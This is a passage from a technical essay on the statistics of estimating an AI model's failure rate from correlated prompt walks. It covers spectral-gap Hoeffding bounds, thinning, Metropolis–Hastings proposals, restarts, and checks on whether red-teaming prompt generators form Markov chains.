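Neal and Rosenthal (2023) prove this in *Efficiency of Reversible MCMC Methods* with little more than linear algebra. Salmon and Rosenthal (2024) prove the version for infinite state spaces, where an integral replaces the sum, in *Comparing the Efficiency of General State Space Reversible MCMC Algorithms*. They credit the formula to Kipnis and Varadhan. In the formula, any variance from chance in the model's responses is multiplied by 1.

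For example, if a walk changes a prompt's tone quickly (eigenvalue 0.5) and its topic slowly (eigenvalue 0.99), and failures depend on each separately, then correlation multiplies the variance by a weighted average of 3 and 199.

| Share of the variance that depends on topic | Factor |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3 |
| 1% | 5 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 100% | 199 |

The gap bound for λ = 0.99 always assumes the last row.

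Some theorems do take account of the particular f. In *Function-Specific Mixing Times and Concentration Away from Equilibrium*, Rabinovich, Ramdas and colleagues (2016) define a mixing time for a single function, the number of steps after which the expected value of f is close to its long-run average from any start. If T is the mixing time for a distance of ε/2, their bound has the exponent ε²n/(8T). If failures depend only on tone and p is 0.1, T is 7 for ε = 0.02, and a margin of ±0.02 at 95% requires about 516,000 evaluations. This is a little under half fewer than the 918,000 required by the ordinary bound with λ = 0.99, but a factor of 3 would require only about 14,000.

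The evaluator can use even this saving only if they know that failures don't depend on topic, which is a claim about the model under test. Rabinovich and colleagues also define a spectral gap for a single function, using only the eigenvectors that f has a component along, but they warn that it is brittle. The slightest dependence on topic moves the relevant eigenvalue from 0.5 to 0.99, though the true variance changes much less, as the second row of the table shows. Their finer bounds allow for such weak dependence, but the evaluator must supply an estimate of how weak it is.

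### When correlation is negative

Small changes to a prompt normally give positive correlation, and a short calculation shows why. Let s be the probability that the verdict differs between one prompt and the next. For fixed verdicts, the correlation between neighbouring results is

1 − s / (2p(1 − p))

Two independent prompts get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at a failure rate of p = 0.1. Consecutive verdicts in a walk are positively correlated if a step changes the verdict less often than this. A negative correlation would require steps to change the verdict more often, which is unlikely when each step only slightly rewords the prompt.

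A walk can still be designed to have negative correlation, which makes the estimate more accurate than independent sampling does. The results in both papers on reversible chains imply that a reversible chain is at least as accurate as independent sampling for every f exactly when its only positive eigenvalue is the 1 that every chain has. Statisticians call such chains antithetic. The guaranteed gain is tiny, however. A chain's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its probabilities of staying put, which can't be negative. Since one eigenvalue is 1, the other N − 1 add up to at least −1, so the largest of them is at least −1/(N − 1). For the least favourable f, the factor on the variance is therefore at least (N − 2)/N, which is 0.999998 for a million prompts. Replacing a negative λ with 0, as the theorems do, therefore barely weakens them.

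The gain can be large for a particular f. Neal and Rosenthal point to a chain with one eigenvalue of −1 and all the others, apart from the usual 1, equal to 0. If f lies entirely along the eigenvector for −1, the long-run variance is zero. When half of the target distribution is short prompts and half is long ones, an evaluator can build this chain by alternating between a fresh short prompt and a fresh long one. If length alone decided every verdict, the estimate would be almost exact. With the failure rates used earlier, 10% on long prompts and 0.1% on short ones, alternating removes only about 5% of the variance, because most of the variance is among prompts of the same length. This design also needs a new prompt at every step, so it doesn't reduce the work of producing each prompt.

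Sampling a fixed pool of prompts without replacement gives negative correlation too, since each failure drawn leaves fewer in the pool. It isn't a Markov chain on prompts because the next draw depends on all the earlier ones, but it has its own Hoeffding-type bound, which Serfling proved. As *Concentration inequalities on the multislice and for sampling without replacement* (2020) states it, the bound divides the exponent 2nε² by

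1 − (n − 1)/N

where N is now the size of the pool. For ±0.02 at 95%, a pool of 10,000 prompts requires 3,157 evaluations and a pool of 5,000 requires 2,400, compared with 4,612 for independent draws. With a million prompts in the pool the number is 4,590, so there is hardly any saving. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) improves the factor slightly for samples of more than half the pool.

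These smaller numbers apply to the failure rate within the pool. If the pool is an independent sample from a wider target distribution, a random subset of n prompts from it is the same as n independent draws from the target, so an interval for the target's failure rate still requires 4,612 evaluations.

### Three prices

The cost comparison needs the price of an independent prompt from the target distribution, the price of changing a prompt into the next one, and the price of an evaluation. Write them as c_new, c_change and c_eval, and let n₀ be the number of evaluations that independent prompts require. The totals are

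independent prompts: n₀ (c_new + c_eval)

walk: c_new + τ n₀ (c_change + c_eval)

The single c_new in the second line pays for a first prompt drawn from the target.

As an illustration, an independent prompt might cost $5 if a specialist writes it, a change by a small program $0.002, and an evaluation $0.05. Estimating the failure rate to within ±0.02 at 95% confidence then costs about $23,300 with independent prompts, almost all of it for writing. At λ = 0.9 the walk costs about $4,560, although it uses 19 times as many evaluations. The walk remains cheaper until τ reaches about 97, which corresponds to λ = 0.98.

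If the evaluator can draw independent prompts at $0.002 each, for instance from a log of user queries or a program that generates them, independent sampling costs about $240 and there is no reason to use the walk.

Survey researchers sometimes cannot draw independent samples at all. For example, there is no list of people who inject drugs from which to draw a random sample, so researchers recruit a few and pay them to pass coupons to friends, who pass on coupons in turn. Rohe (2017), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, reports that over 460 studies in 69 countries have used this method, and analyses it as a Markov process on the social network.

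### Evaluating only some of the prompts

In the example, about 96% of the walk's cost is for evaluations, most of which repeat what their neighbours have shown. The evaluator can let the walk run and evaluate only every k-th prompt, which is called thinning. The evaluated prompts still form a Markov chain, one of whose steps is k steps of the original walk. Its stationary distribution is the same, and its second eigenvalue is λᵏ. The correlation penalty becomes

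τₖ = (1 + λᵏ)/(1 − λᵏ)

At λ = 0.9 and k = 20, λᵏ is 0.12 and the penalty falls from 19 to 1.28. The number of evaluations drops to 5,888, spread over a walk of about 118,000 prompts.

| Design (costs rounded to $10) | Evaluations | Cost of prompts | Cost of evaluations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 4,612 | $23,060 | $230 | $23,290 |
| Full walk, λ = 0.9 | 87,611 | $180 | $4,380 | $4,560 |
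| Every 20th prompt, λ = 0.9 | 5,888 | $240 | $290 | $530 |

Textbooks on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which estimates averages from simulated chains, mostly advise against thinning. Owen (2015), in *Statistically efficient thinning of a Markov chain sampler*, quotes one article that offers a "justification for the ban against subsampling" and another that calls thinning "always inefficient". The advice is correct for a walk of fixed length whose results are all available, since throwing results away can't improve the average. It doesn't apply to a fixed budget when each result costs money, because the money saved on evaluations pays for a longer walk. *Analyzing MCMC Output* (2019) also makes an exception for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate relative to a step of the chain.

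Owen calculates how much thinning pays when the autocorrelation at lag k is λᵏ, as in the sticky walk. Let θ be the price of an evaluation divided by the price of a step. The full walk costs

(1 + θ)/(k + θ) × τ/τₖ

times as much as the thinned walk for the same accuracy. In the example θ is 25 and the ratio is 8.6. It can never exceed 1 + θ, here 26, however slow the walk. At λ = 0.9, some thinning pays as soon as an evaluation costs more than about 0.6% of a step. With zero or negative autocorrelation, thinning never helps.

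The exact choice of k matters little. The best value in the example is 22, which costs about $2 less than 20, while k = 10 costs about $670 and k = 50 about $700. Owen reports a rule of thumb from Hans Andersen for slow walks with expensive evaluations, which is to thin until steps and evaluations each take about half of the money. That would give k = 25 here, with a cost within 1% of the lowest. Once the evaluated prompts are nearly independent, further steps between them add to the cost without improving accuracy. *Efficient subsampling-rate selection for practical Multilevel Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2026) finds a similar turning point in a scheme where a coarse chain supplies proposals to a finer one. Past a certain subsampling rate, the cost per effective sample rises considerably.

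Some walks often reject the change they propose and keep the same prompt. Owen notes that if the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, the evaluator can reuse the old verdict. He cites an acceptance rate of 23.4% as the most efficient for one common type of walk in high dimensions. At that rate, and with λ still 0.9, the full walk in the example would cost about $1,200 instead of $4,560. The thinned walk would save almost nothing, because 20 proposals in a row are rejected less than 1% of the time.

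Thinning can't rescue a walk that is too slow. For every independent evaluation that it replaces, the walk has to take at least τ steps, whatever the value of k. So it can be cheaper only if

τ × c_change < c_new

At the example's prices, a walk can cost less than independent prompts only if τ is below 2,500 and λ is below about 0.999. Within that range, thinning greatly reduces the cost. At λ = 0.99, the full walk would cost about $47,700, twice as much as independent prompts, while evaluating only every 110th prompt would reduce the total to about $2,480.

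### What removes the saving

The $530 cost holds only if λ is at most 0.9. If λ is really 0.99, keeping every 20th prompt still leaves a second eigenvalue of 0.82, and the penalty is 10 instead of 1.28. The theorem's upper limit on the probability of an error larger than 0.02 is then above 1, so the interval has no guarantee. With the same thinning, a valid interval would need about 46,000 evaluations and cost $4,150. Clusters often make λ large. Rohe explains that when a social network consists of groups with few ties between them, referrals seldom cross between groups and λ is close to 1. A set of prompts on separate topics can have the same structure. Rohe also cites computer experiments from survey research in which a popular method's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% to 70% of the time because they didn't reflect the dependence.

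If a walk has the wrong stationary distribution, more evaluations will not correct its estimate. Suppose long and short prompts fail at the same rates as before, and one prompt in twenty is long in the target distribution. A walk that lengthens prompts until half of them are long will converge on a failure rate of about 5% instead of 0.6%. Thinning doesn't change the stationary distribution, so the cheaper thinned walk converges on the same wrong estimate. Independent prompts may cost $5 each because nobody has a formula for the target distribution, and without a formula it is also hard to show that a cheap walk has the right stationary distribution.

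A step costs much more if the walk has to query the tested model before it can move, for example because it keeps or drops a change depending on the response. Each step then costs at least as much as an evaluation, so thinning saves no money. At $0.052 for a step with its evaluation, the walk of 118,000 prompts would cost about $6,100, while using every result would cost $4,560. Even then, the walk is cheaper than independent sampling only if an independent prompt costs more than about $0.94. Using responses to choose the next prompt also tends to bias the walk towards failures, and the evaluator has to correct the estimate for this.

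The formulas also assume that each prompt leads to one next prompt. Many generators produce several variants of each prompt and then variants of those, which makes a tree. Rohe shows that if each prompt has more than 1/λ² successors on average, the standard error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, provided that failures depend at least partly on the slowest-changing feature. At λ = 0.9 the threshold is 1.23, so two variants per prompt exceed it. With two variants, quadrupling the number of evaluations would reduce the standard error by about 19%, whereas on a single walk it would halve it.

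## Building a prompt walk with a known long-run distribution and gap

The Hoeffding bound for walks requires a known stationary distribution and a proved upper limit on λ. Three constructions give an evaluator at least part of this: a walk over a fixed pool of prompts, the Metropolis–Hastings rule for accepting or rejecting changes, and restarts from fresh prompts.

### A walk over a fixed pool

Suppose the evaluator has collected N prompts, and the target distribution gives each one probability 1/N. The evaluator links similar prompts, and at every step the walk follows one of the current prompt's links at random. Every link must work in both directions. If the evaluator links each prompt to its ten nearest neighbours, they also have to add any missing reverse links, because A can be among B's ten nearest without B being among A's.

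Rohe models coupon referrals as a walk of this kind and gives the stationary probability of a vertex as its number of links divided by the sum of those numbers over all vertices. If prompt i has dᵢ links and the sum is S, a walk started from this distribution is at i with probability dᵢ/S and then takes any particular link with probability 1/dᵢ. It therefore crosses every link in each direction with probability 1/S, so the distribution is stationary and the walk is reversible.

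In an illustrative pool of four prompts, A, B and C are all linked to one another, and D is linked only to C.

| Prompt | Links | Long-run share of visits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| D | 1 | 1/8 | 2 |

If the model fails only on D, the failure rate in the pool is 25%, but the plain average along the walk tends to 12.5%. The last column gives each prompt's weight, which is the average number of links divided by the prompt's own number of links. If each result is multiplied by its prompt's weight, the average tends to 25% instead. Rohe calls this the inverse probability weighted estimator. Survey researchers rarely know the average number of links in a social network and have to estimate it from the sample, but the owner of a prompt pool can count the links.

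The evaluator can also compute λ, because the pool is finite and the transition matrix is known. For the four prompts, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.229, −0.5 and −0.729. Because the walk is reversible, the Hoeffding bound uses only the second largest of these, so λ is 0.229 and the correlation penalty τ is 1.6. For a large pool, the usual iterative methods approach the second eigenvalue from below, so stopping too early underestimates λ. If the pool splits into two groups with no link between them, λ is 1 and no number of evaluations is enough.

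Reweighting also requires more evaluations. A weighted result can be as large as the largest weight, here 2, and the number of evaluations in the Hoeffding bound grows with the square of the range. The four-prompt walk therefore needs 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as many evaluations as independent prompts. If the average prompt in a pool has 20 links and the least-linked has 2, the largest weight is 10 and reweighting multiplies the number of evaluations by 100.

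The more serious objection is that anyone who can write down the transition matrix already has a list of the prompts and can sample from it independently. Researchers walk through social networks because they have no such list. *Improving Random Walk Estimation Accuracy with Uniform Restarts* (Avrachenkov, Ribeiro and Towsley, 2010) gives the example of MySpace, where only about one in ten random user numbers belonged to a valid account. An evaluator whose program generates neighbouring prompts on demand also lacks a list, and so has no matrix from which to compute λ. The pool walk is still useful for testing methods that estimate λ from a run, because the true λ is known.

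### The Metropolis–Hastings rule

The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm turns almost any way of changing prompts into a walk with a chosen stationary distribution. Let Q(x→y) be the probability that the generator, given prompt x, proposes prompt y. The walk moves from x to the proposal y with probability

min(1, π(y)Q(y→x) / (π(x)Q(x→y)))

and otherwise stays at x, which then counts once more in the average. Leaving out these repeats would bias the estimate.

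If the current prompt is drawn from π, the probability that it is x and the next is y is π(x)Q(x→y) times the acceptance probability. This product equals the smaller of π(x)Q(x→y) and π(y)Q(y→x). Exchanging x and y doesn't change it, so the walk is reversible and π is stationary.

As an example with illustrative numbers, let x be "Count the days from 3 March to 9 April" and y be "How many days lie between 3 March and 9 April?". Suppose y is half as likely as x under the target distribution, and the generator turns x into y with probability 0.02 and y into x with probability 0.008. The ratio for a move from x to y is 0.5 × 0.008/0.02 = 0.2. The evaluator draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.37, and because it is above 0.2, the walk stays at x. The ratio for a move from y to x is 5, so the walk always makes that move when the generator proposes it.

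Now suppose the evaluator ignores Q and accepts y with probability 0.5, the ratio of the target probabilities. At each step, the walk then moves from x to y with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and from y to x with probability 0.008. If these were the only two prompts, the walk would spend 1.25 times as long at y as at x, when under the target distribution it should spend half as long. The generator's preference for one wording therefore biases the estimated failure rate.

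On a prompt pool, the acceptance rule can replace reweighting. The generator proposes each of x's links with equal probability, so for a uniform target the walk accepts a move from x to y with probability min(1, d_x/d_y), where d_x and d_y are the numbers of links at x and y. Ribeiro and Towsley compare such a walk with the plain one in *On the Estimation Accuracy of Degree Distributions from Graph Sampling*. For the four prompts, λ rises from 0.229 to 2/3 because the walk rejects some moves, but no result has a weight above 1. The penalty is 5, compared with 6.4 for the reweighted walk.

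### A language model as proposer

A language model can propose much more natural changes than a program that swaps words, and it can also supply Q. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The product of these probabilities is Q(x→y). To get Q(y→x), the evaluator gives the model y with the same instruction and computes the probability of x, without generating any text.

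Both numbers must be computed for the generator as the evaluator runs it. If the model chooses only among the 40 most likely tokens at each position, and x contains a token outside that set, then Q(y→x) is zero and the walk must reject y. If the model reasons at length before it writes the new prompt, Q is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to that prompt, which is infeasible to compute.

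*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to whole prompts. Its target is the joint probability of a question and a fixed answer under a small language model, so the walk favors readable questions that lead to that answer. Each step replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, inserts one with probability 0.2, or deletes one with probability 0.2. In a text of ten tokens, the walk proposes a particular insertion with probability 0.2 × 1/11 times the model's probability for the new token, and the deletion that undoes it has probability 0.2 × 1/11. Inserting a token with a model probability of 0.05 therefore multiplies the acceptance ratio by 20.

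In *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), each proposal cuts the text at a random position and lets a model rewrite everything after the cut. The probability of the reverse move is easy to find because the old text is also a possible continuation from the same cut. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses similar moves to steer a walk towards rare outputs, which then requires a correction. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) starts from a target equal to the base model's distribution multiplied by a reward factor. If the base model also makes the proposals, its probabilities cancel and only the difference in reward remains. With a different proposer, the evaluator has to track both models' probabilities.

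Many evaluators can access a model only through an interface that returns text without probabilities. Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, face this problem in a system that improves written hypotheses, and they drop the Q ratio and the hypotheses' prior probabilities. They state that this breaks exact detailed balance (the reversibility condition) and describe the result as a "pragmatic MCMC-like algorithm" whose target only approximates the intended one. This may be acceptable for finding good hypotheses, but estimating a failure rate requires a known distribution, and they give no bound on the difference between the actual and intended targets.

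The Q ratio is unnecessary if the generator draws from the target's own conditional distribution. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (2026) describes a walk that picks a sentence at random and draws its replacement with a probability that depends on the score of the complete new text. A filter may reject the replacement, provided it is equally likely to reject the reverse change. The stationary distribution is then known, but it is unique only if accepted rewrites can lead from any text to any other. The evaluator must also be able to score every admissible replacement, which is realistic for a short list of alternatives but not for free rewriting.

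Metropolis–Hastings also requires a formula for the target distribution, though only up to a constant factor. A log of user queries provides samples from the target but no formula. A language model that writes prompts provides both, but then the evaluator can generate independent prompts instead. The method is most useful when the evaluator can compute a prompt's target probability up to a constant factor but can't sample from the target directly. For example, the target might be a language model's distribution over prompts, restricted to those that obey a formal grammar. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) samples from such distributions and notes that the normalizing factor, a sum over all texts the grammar allows, cancels in the acceptance ratio.

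### What acceptance leaves unknown

None of this bounds λ from above. Karan and Du warn that a poor starting point or proposal can make the mixing time exponential, and that long texts make the problem worse. *On the complexity of standard and waste-free SMC samplers* (2026) calls the assumption of a spectral gap "a strong requirement" even for the continuous problems statisticians usually study. *BayesPrompt*'s evidence for convergence is that two versions of the walk, with different proposals, reach the same average log-probability, but they could do so while both missing a large group of prompts.

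The acceptance rate does give a lower limit on λ. If a reversible walk stays at prompt x with probability h, then λ is at least (h − π(x))/(1 − π(x)), which follows from tracking the deviation that singles out x. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report an acceptance rate of about 2%. At that average rate, h is 0.98 or more for at least one prompt, so λ is at least about 0.98 unless that prompt makes up a sizeable share of the target. The penalty is then at least 99, and a margin of ±0.02 at 95% confidence requires at least 456,000 steps. If verdicts are fixed, the evaluator could reuse the old result after each rejection and would need only about 9,100 new ones. But λ could be higher at the same acceptance rate, for example 0.9999.

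### Restarts from the target

Restarts give an upper bound on λ even if the evaluator doesn't know how well the changes mix. Suppose a step P preserves the target distribution π, and with probability r the evaluator replaces that step with an independent draw from π. Let h be any function with mean zero under π.

1. A restart turns the expected value of h into its average, 0, so one step turns h into (1 − r)Ph.
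2. P preserves π, so taking its expected value cannot increase the root-mean-square size of h, and the whole step multiplies that size by at most 1 − r.

Hence λ ≤ 1 − r. The argument doesn't require reversibility, and it holds even if P never leaves the current topic. The evaluator can therefore replace λ with 1 − r in the Hoeffding bound.

The catch appears when one counts the restarts. The penalty for λ = 1 − r is (2 − r)/r, so the walk needs n₀(2 − r)/r evaluations, where n₀ is the number for independent prompts. A fraction r of them are restarts, which makes about

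(2 − r) n₀

independent draws from the target. For any r below 1, that is more than n₀.

| Restart probability r | Bound on λ | Evaluations for ±0.02 at 95% | Restarts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4,612 | 4,612 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13,834 | 6,917 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 87,611 | 8,761 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 917,609 | 9,176 |

At r = 0.1, the evaluator draws 8,761 independent prompts for the restarted walk, while independent sampling would need only 4,612. At the earlier illustrative prices ($5 for a new prompt, $0.002 for a change and $0.05 for an evaluation), the restarted walk costs about $48,300 and independent sampling about $23,300.

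The guarantee must hold even if P leaves every prompt unchanged, as in the sticky walk, where the uneven streak lengths nearly double the number of independent draws needed. Restarting after exactly every tenth prompt removes this effect. The blocks of ten are then independent, and each has an average between 0 and 1 with expected value p, so the ordinary Hoeffding inequality requires 4,612 blocks. Each block needs one independent draw, so this still saves no draws compared with sampling every prompt independently.

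Restarts reduce the number of fresh prompts drawn below n₀ only if P is known to mix without them. If λ_P is the second eigenvalue of P, the restarted walk has λ = (1 − r)λ_P and needs fewer than n₀ restarts exactly when λ_P < 1/(1 + r). With λ_P = 0.8 and r = 0.1, restarts shorten the walk from 41,500 evaluations to 28,326 and use about 2,830 fresh prompts. The evaluator can claim this only with a separate proof that λ_P ≤ 0.8, and restarts were meant to make that kind of proof unnecessary.

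### Restarts hidden in other walks

Some Metropolis–Hastings walks already include restarts, and their gap is known. In the scheme of Karan and Du, each step cuts the text at a uniformly random position and the proposing model rewrites everything after the cut. Suppose that all texts have T tokens and the target is the proposing model's own distribution. The walk then accepts every proposal. With probability 1/T the cut falls before the first token and the model writes a completely new text, so λ is at most 1 − 1/T. The first token can change only in that event, so λ is also at least 1 − 1/T. For prompts of 50 tokens, λ is 0.98 and the penalty is 99. The penalty is this large even though each step rewrites about half the prompt on average, because the walk redraws the first token only about once every 50 steps.

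The same reasoning applies to proposals that don't depend on the current prompt. Suppose the generator draws y from a fixed distribution q, and no prompt is more than w times as likely under π as under q. From any x, the walk then moves to y with probability at least π(y)/w, which is equivalent to restarting from the target with probability 1/w. So λ ≤ 1 − 1/w. *Improved Bounds for Context-Dependent Evolutionary Models Using Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses this type of walk as a component because a bound on its gap "follows easily".

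An evaluator who knows w can do better with rejection sampling, which draws x from q and keeps it with probability π(x)/(w q(x)). The kept prompts are independent draws from the target. For w = 10, obtaining 4,612 of them takes about 46,000 proposals, and only those 4,612 need evaluation. The guarantee for the walk requires 87,611 proposals.

### Restarts that change the distribution

The bound of 1 − r requires restarts from the same distribution that P preserves. A pool walk without the acceptance rule visits prompts in proportion to their links, so restarting it from a uniformly random prompt, as PageRank does with web pages, changes its stationary distribution. Avrachenkov and colleagues warn that restarts at a fixed rate can distort the distribution significantly, so their walk restarts with probability α/(d + α) at a prompt with d links, where α is a number the evaluator chooses. This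 is equivalent to adding a weak link between every pair of prompts, so the walk is reversible and its stationary probabilities are proportional to d + α. It also makes reweighting milder. In the pool with an average of 20 links and a minimum of 2, α = 2 lowers the largest weight from 10 to 5.5.

They suggest setting α to a tenth of the average number of links, or 2 in this pool, for a gap of about 0.1. Their derivation assumes a small α and two clusters with the same average number of links. Avrachenkov and Bogdanov (2018), in *Analysis of Relaxation Time in Random Walk with Jumps*, prove a gap of at least α/(d_max + α) for every pool. If the best-connected prompt has 200 links, this bound is only about 0.01. They also found weighted networks on which adding jumps makes the walk slower. An evaluator should therefore base an interval on the proved bound rather than the rule of thumb.

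### Restarting an uncorrected generator

A generator often changes prompts with no acceptance rule, and its long-run behaviour can be odd. Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, gave models a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and asked for another such word. In 20,000 generations, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, while Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline". GPT-5 Nano's transitions were consistent with reversibility in all 140 testable loops of three words. But the model determines the stationary distribution here, and reversibility doesn't make that distribution the target.

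Restarting such a generator from a list of seed prompts prevents it from getting stuck. Let σ be the distribution of seeds and M one change by the generator. At a late point in the walk, the number of changes since the last restart is k with probability r(1 − r)ᵏ, so the stationary distribution is

ν = r Σ (1 − r)ᵏ σMᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

A prompt drawn from ν is a seed that the generator has changed a geometrically distributed number of times. At r = 0.1, the average is nine changes, and one prompt in ten is an unchanged seed. *Personalized PageRank Estimation in Undirected Graphs* (2026) describes PageRank the same way, as the end point of a walk that stops with a fixed probability at each step. The evaluator estimates the failure rate under ν. Using that estimate as the failure rate for user queries requires evidence that the two distributions agree.

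The proof that λ ≤ 1 − r fails here because M doesn't preserve ν and can make a deviation larger. A weaker bound follows from Dobrushin's coefficient, the largest difference that the choice of starting prompt can make to the probability of any event one step later. Whatever the starting prompt, the walk restarts from σ with probability r, so the coefficient is at most 1 − r. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, set out the inequality that links this to λ. Dobrushin's coefficient is an upper limit on how much of the χ² divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, can survive one step. For a walk in its stationary distribution, the surviving fraction is at most the square of the largest correlation between any function of one prompt and any function of the next, and that correlation is λ. Therefore λ² ≤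 1 − r, or

λ ≤ √(1 − r)

*Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) restates the underlying result that Dobrushin's coefficient bounds the contraction of almost all divergences in this family.

No better bound holds for every generator. With a single seed and a generator that always appends the same word, one step multiplies the root-mean-square size of a deviation that is zero at the seed by exactly √(1 − r). Apart from 1, the eigenvalues of a restarted chain are at most 1 − r in absolute value, and *PowerWalk* (2016), a method for computing PageRank, uses the corresponding gap of r in a Chernoff bound for random walks. An evaluator shouldn't use that gap in the Hoeffding bound, because λ can exceed all of those eigenvalues when the chain isn't reversible.

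At r = 0.1, the bound on λ is 0.949 and the penalty is 38. A margin of ±0.02 at 95% confidence then requires 175,101 evaluations, of which about 17,500 are restarts. As r shrinks, the number of restarts approaches 4n₀.

Sampling directly from ν using its formula is much cheaper than running the walk. The evaluator picks a seed at random, draws k with probability r(1 − r)ᵏ, applies k changes and evaluates only the final prompt. Each repetition gives an independent draw from ν, so 4,612 evaluations are enough, and the evaluator doesn't need to know λ. The draws require about 41,500 changes in total. If reusing stored seeds is free, the total cost at the earlier prices is about $310. The walk would cost about $9,070, or about $720 if the evaluator thinned it to every 40th prompt.

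## Checking whether a red-teaming generator is a Markov chain at all

The formulas for restarted walks assume that every change follows the same rule and uses only the current prompt. Red-teaming generators, which search for prompts that make a model fail, often violate these assumptions. Some keep a pool of earlier prompts and favour the ones that scored well, and some learn from their results during the run. The spectral-gap bounds apply only to a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the target distribution. An evaluator can check much of this by reading the generator's code before running any evaluations.

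### Four questions about the code

A red-teaming generator is a Markov chain over prompts if the next prompt depends only on the current one. To check this, the evaluator lists everything the program uses to produce a prompt. Anything on the list besides the current prompt must be added to the chain's state. For example, in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text repeatedly, and in one variant they gave the model the previous text as well as the current one, so the state is a pair of texts. If a program keeps a change only when the score rises, the state must include the current prompt's score. If it sends every request within one chat, the state must include the whole conversation.

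The rule that generates each prompt from the previous one may change during a run. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, treat repeated rewriting with one model, one instruction and one set of sampling settings as a Markov chain with a fixed rule. If the evaluator alternates between instructions, the rule changes from step to step. Geng and colleagues note that adding the position in the schedule to the state makes the rule fixed again. However, the enlarged chain has λ = 1, and so no useful spectral gap, because the position advances predictably and a deviation that depends only on the position never shrinks. Picking the instruction at random at every step is simpler, because picking an instruction and applying it is itself one fixed rule. The rule also changes if the provider updates the generator's model during the run.

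With finitely many prompts, a fixed rule always has at least one stationary distribution. It has several if the prompts fall into groups that the changes never connect, and then the long-run failure rate depends on the seed. Geng and colleagues warn that rewriting is not guaranteed to connect all prompts. The earlier rule that rewords prompts but never changes their topic has this problem.

Showing that the walk's long-run distribution matches the target distribution, which defines the failure rate, requires a proof, such as the one behind the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Showing a mismatch can be much easier. The evaluator compares late prompts from the walk with a sample from the target, for example in length and topic. A clear difference rules the generator out, but agreement is only weak evidence, because the two distributions may differ in a feature that nobody measured.

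| Generator | State that makes it a Markov chain | Stationary distribution |
|---|---|---|
| One line of changes | The current prompt | Exists, but there may be several |
| Scored seed pool | The whole pool, with scores and counters | None while the pool grows |
| Archive kept for diversity | The whole archive | Only archives that can't improve further |
| Attacker that learns | The prompt, plus the full history or the model's weights | None while the history grows |

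### One line of changes

A generator that changes each prompt into the next, with a fixed model and instruction, passes the first two tests, but such walks often get stuck. When Geng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B rephrase "We begin with a prologue" and always took the most probable next token, the model alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue". If an evaluator's walk does this, running more evaluations only measures the failure rate on those two prompts.

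With random sampling, the walks last longer. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rewrites from each of 450 sentences. Depending on the source of the sentences, a chain produced between 104 and 163 different sentences on average, and 66% to 76% of chains were still producing new ones in the last 50 steps. To look for a stationary distribution, they fitted a transition matrix to the first half of each chain, with one state for each sentence that appeared at least five times and a single state for all the others. The fitted matrices had spectral gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, which would make a chain's current sentence nearly independent of its starting sentence within about a dozen steps. But the matrices' stationary distributions predicted the second half less well than the plain frequencies from the first half did. They conclude that the chains had not settled after 500 steps.

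Wang and colleagues found more regular behaviour. Over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, each text tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. For GPT-4o, the average edit distance between texts two steps apart was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means identical. The two-step cycles persisted when the researchers raised the sampling temperature, chose at random among four instructions, or alternated among four models. When they also gave the model the previous text, the cycles had three steps. The set-up may explain part of the contrast with the long GPT-4o-mini runs, because Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates per step and continued with the most probable one. Choosing among the candidates at random weakened the cycles.

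Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so some repetition is unsurprising. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied a task closer to prompt mutation. They asked a language model to mutate a short program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result, regardless of its score. Of the 150 chains, 87% visited fewer than 20 program structures, so more than 93% of the mutations in those chains returned to a structure already visited. A conventional operator that replaces a random part of the program reached about 143 structures from the same starting points, so the repetition wasn't due to a shortage of possible programs.

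The result depended heavily on a few words of the instruction. Over 30 chains each, "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 structures, and "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" produced 140. The result also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs in 300 steps, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, counting the starting program. Gurkan and colleagues tested each model only once per instruction, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but the difference between instructions held up across repeated runs.

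A walk that keeps moving can still drift away from the target. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that longer chains of rewriting and translation distort the content more. So even if a walk starts from real user queries, its hundredth prompt may not resemble one.

Gurkan and colleagues recommend running the mutation operator without selection before using it in a search. An evaluator can do this without querying the tested model. The evaluator starts the generator from several seeds, runs it for a few hundred steps, and counts the distinct prompts. If runs from different seeds end in separate small sets, the generator is unsuitable. If they all keep producing new prompts, the long-run distribution is still unknown.

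### A pool of scored seeds

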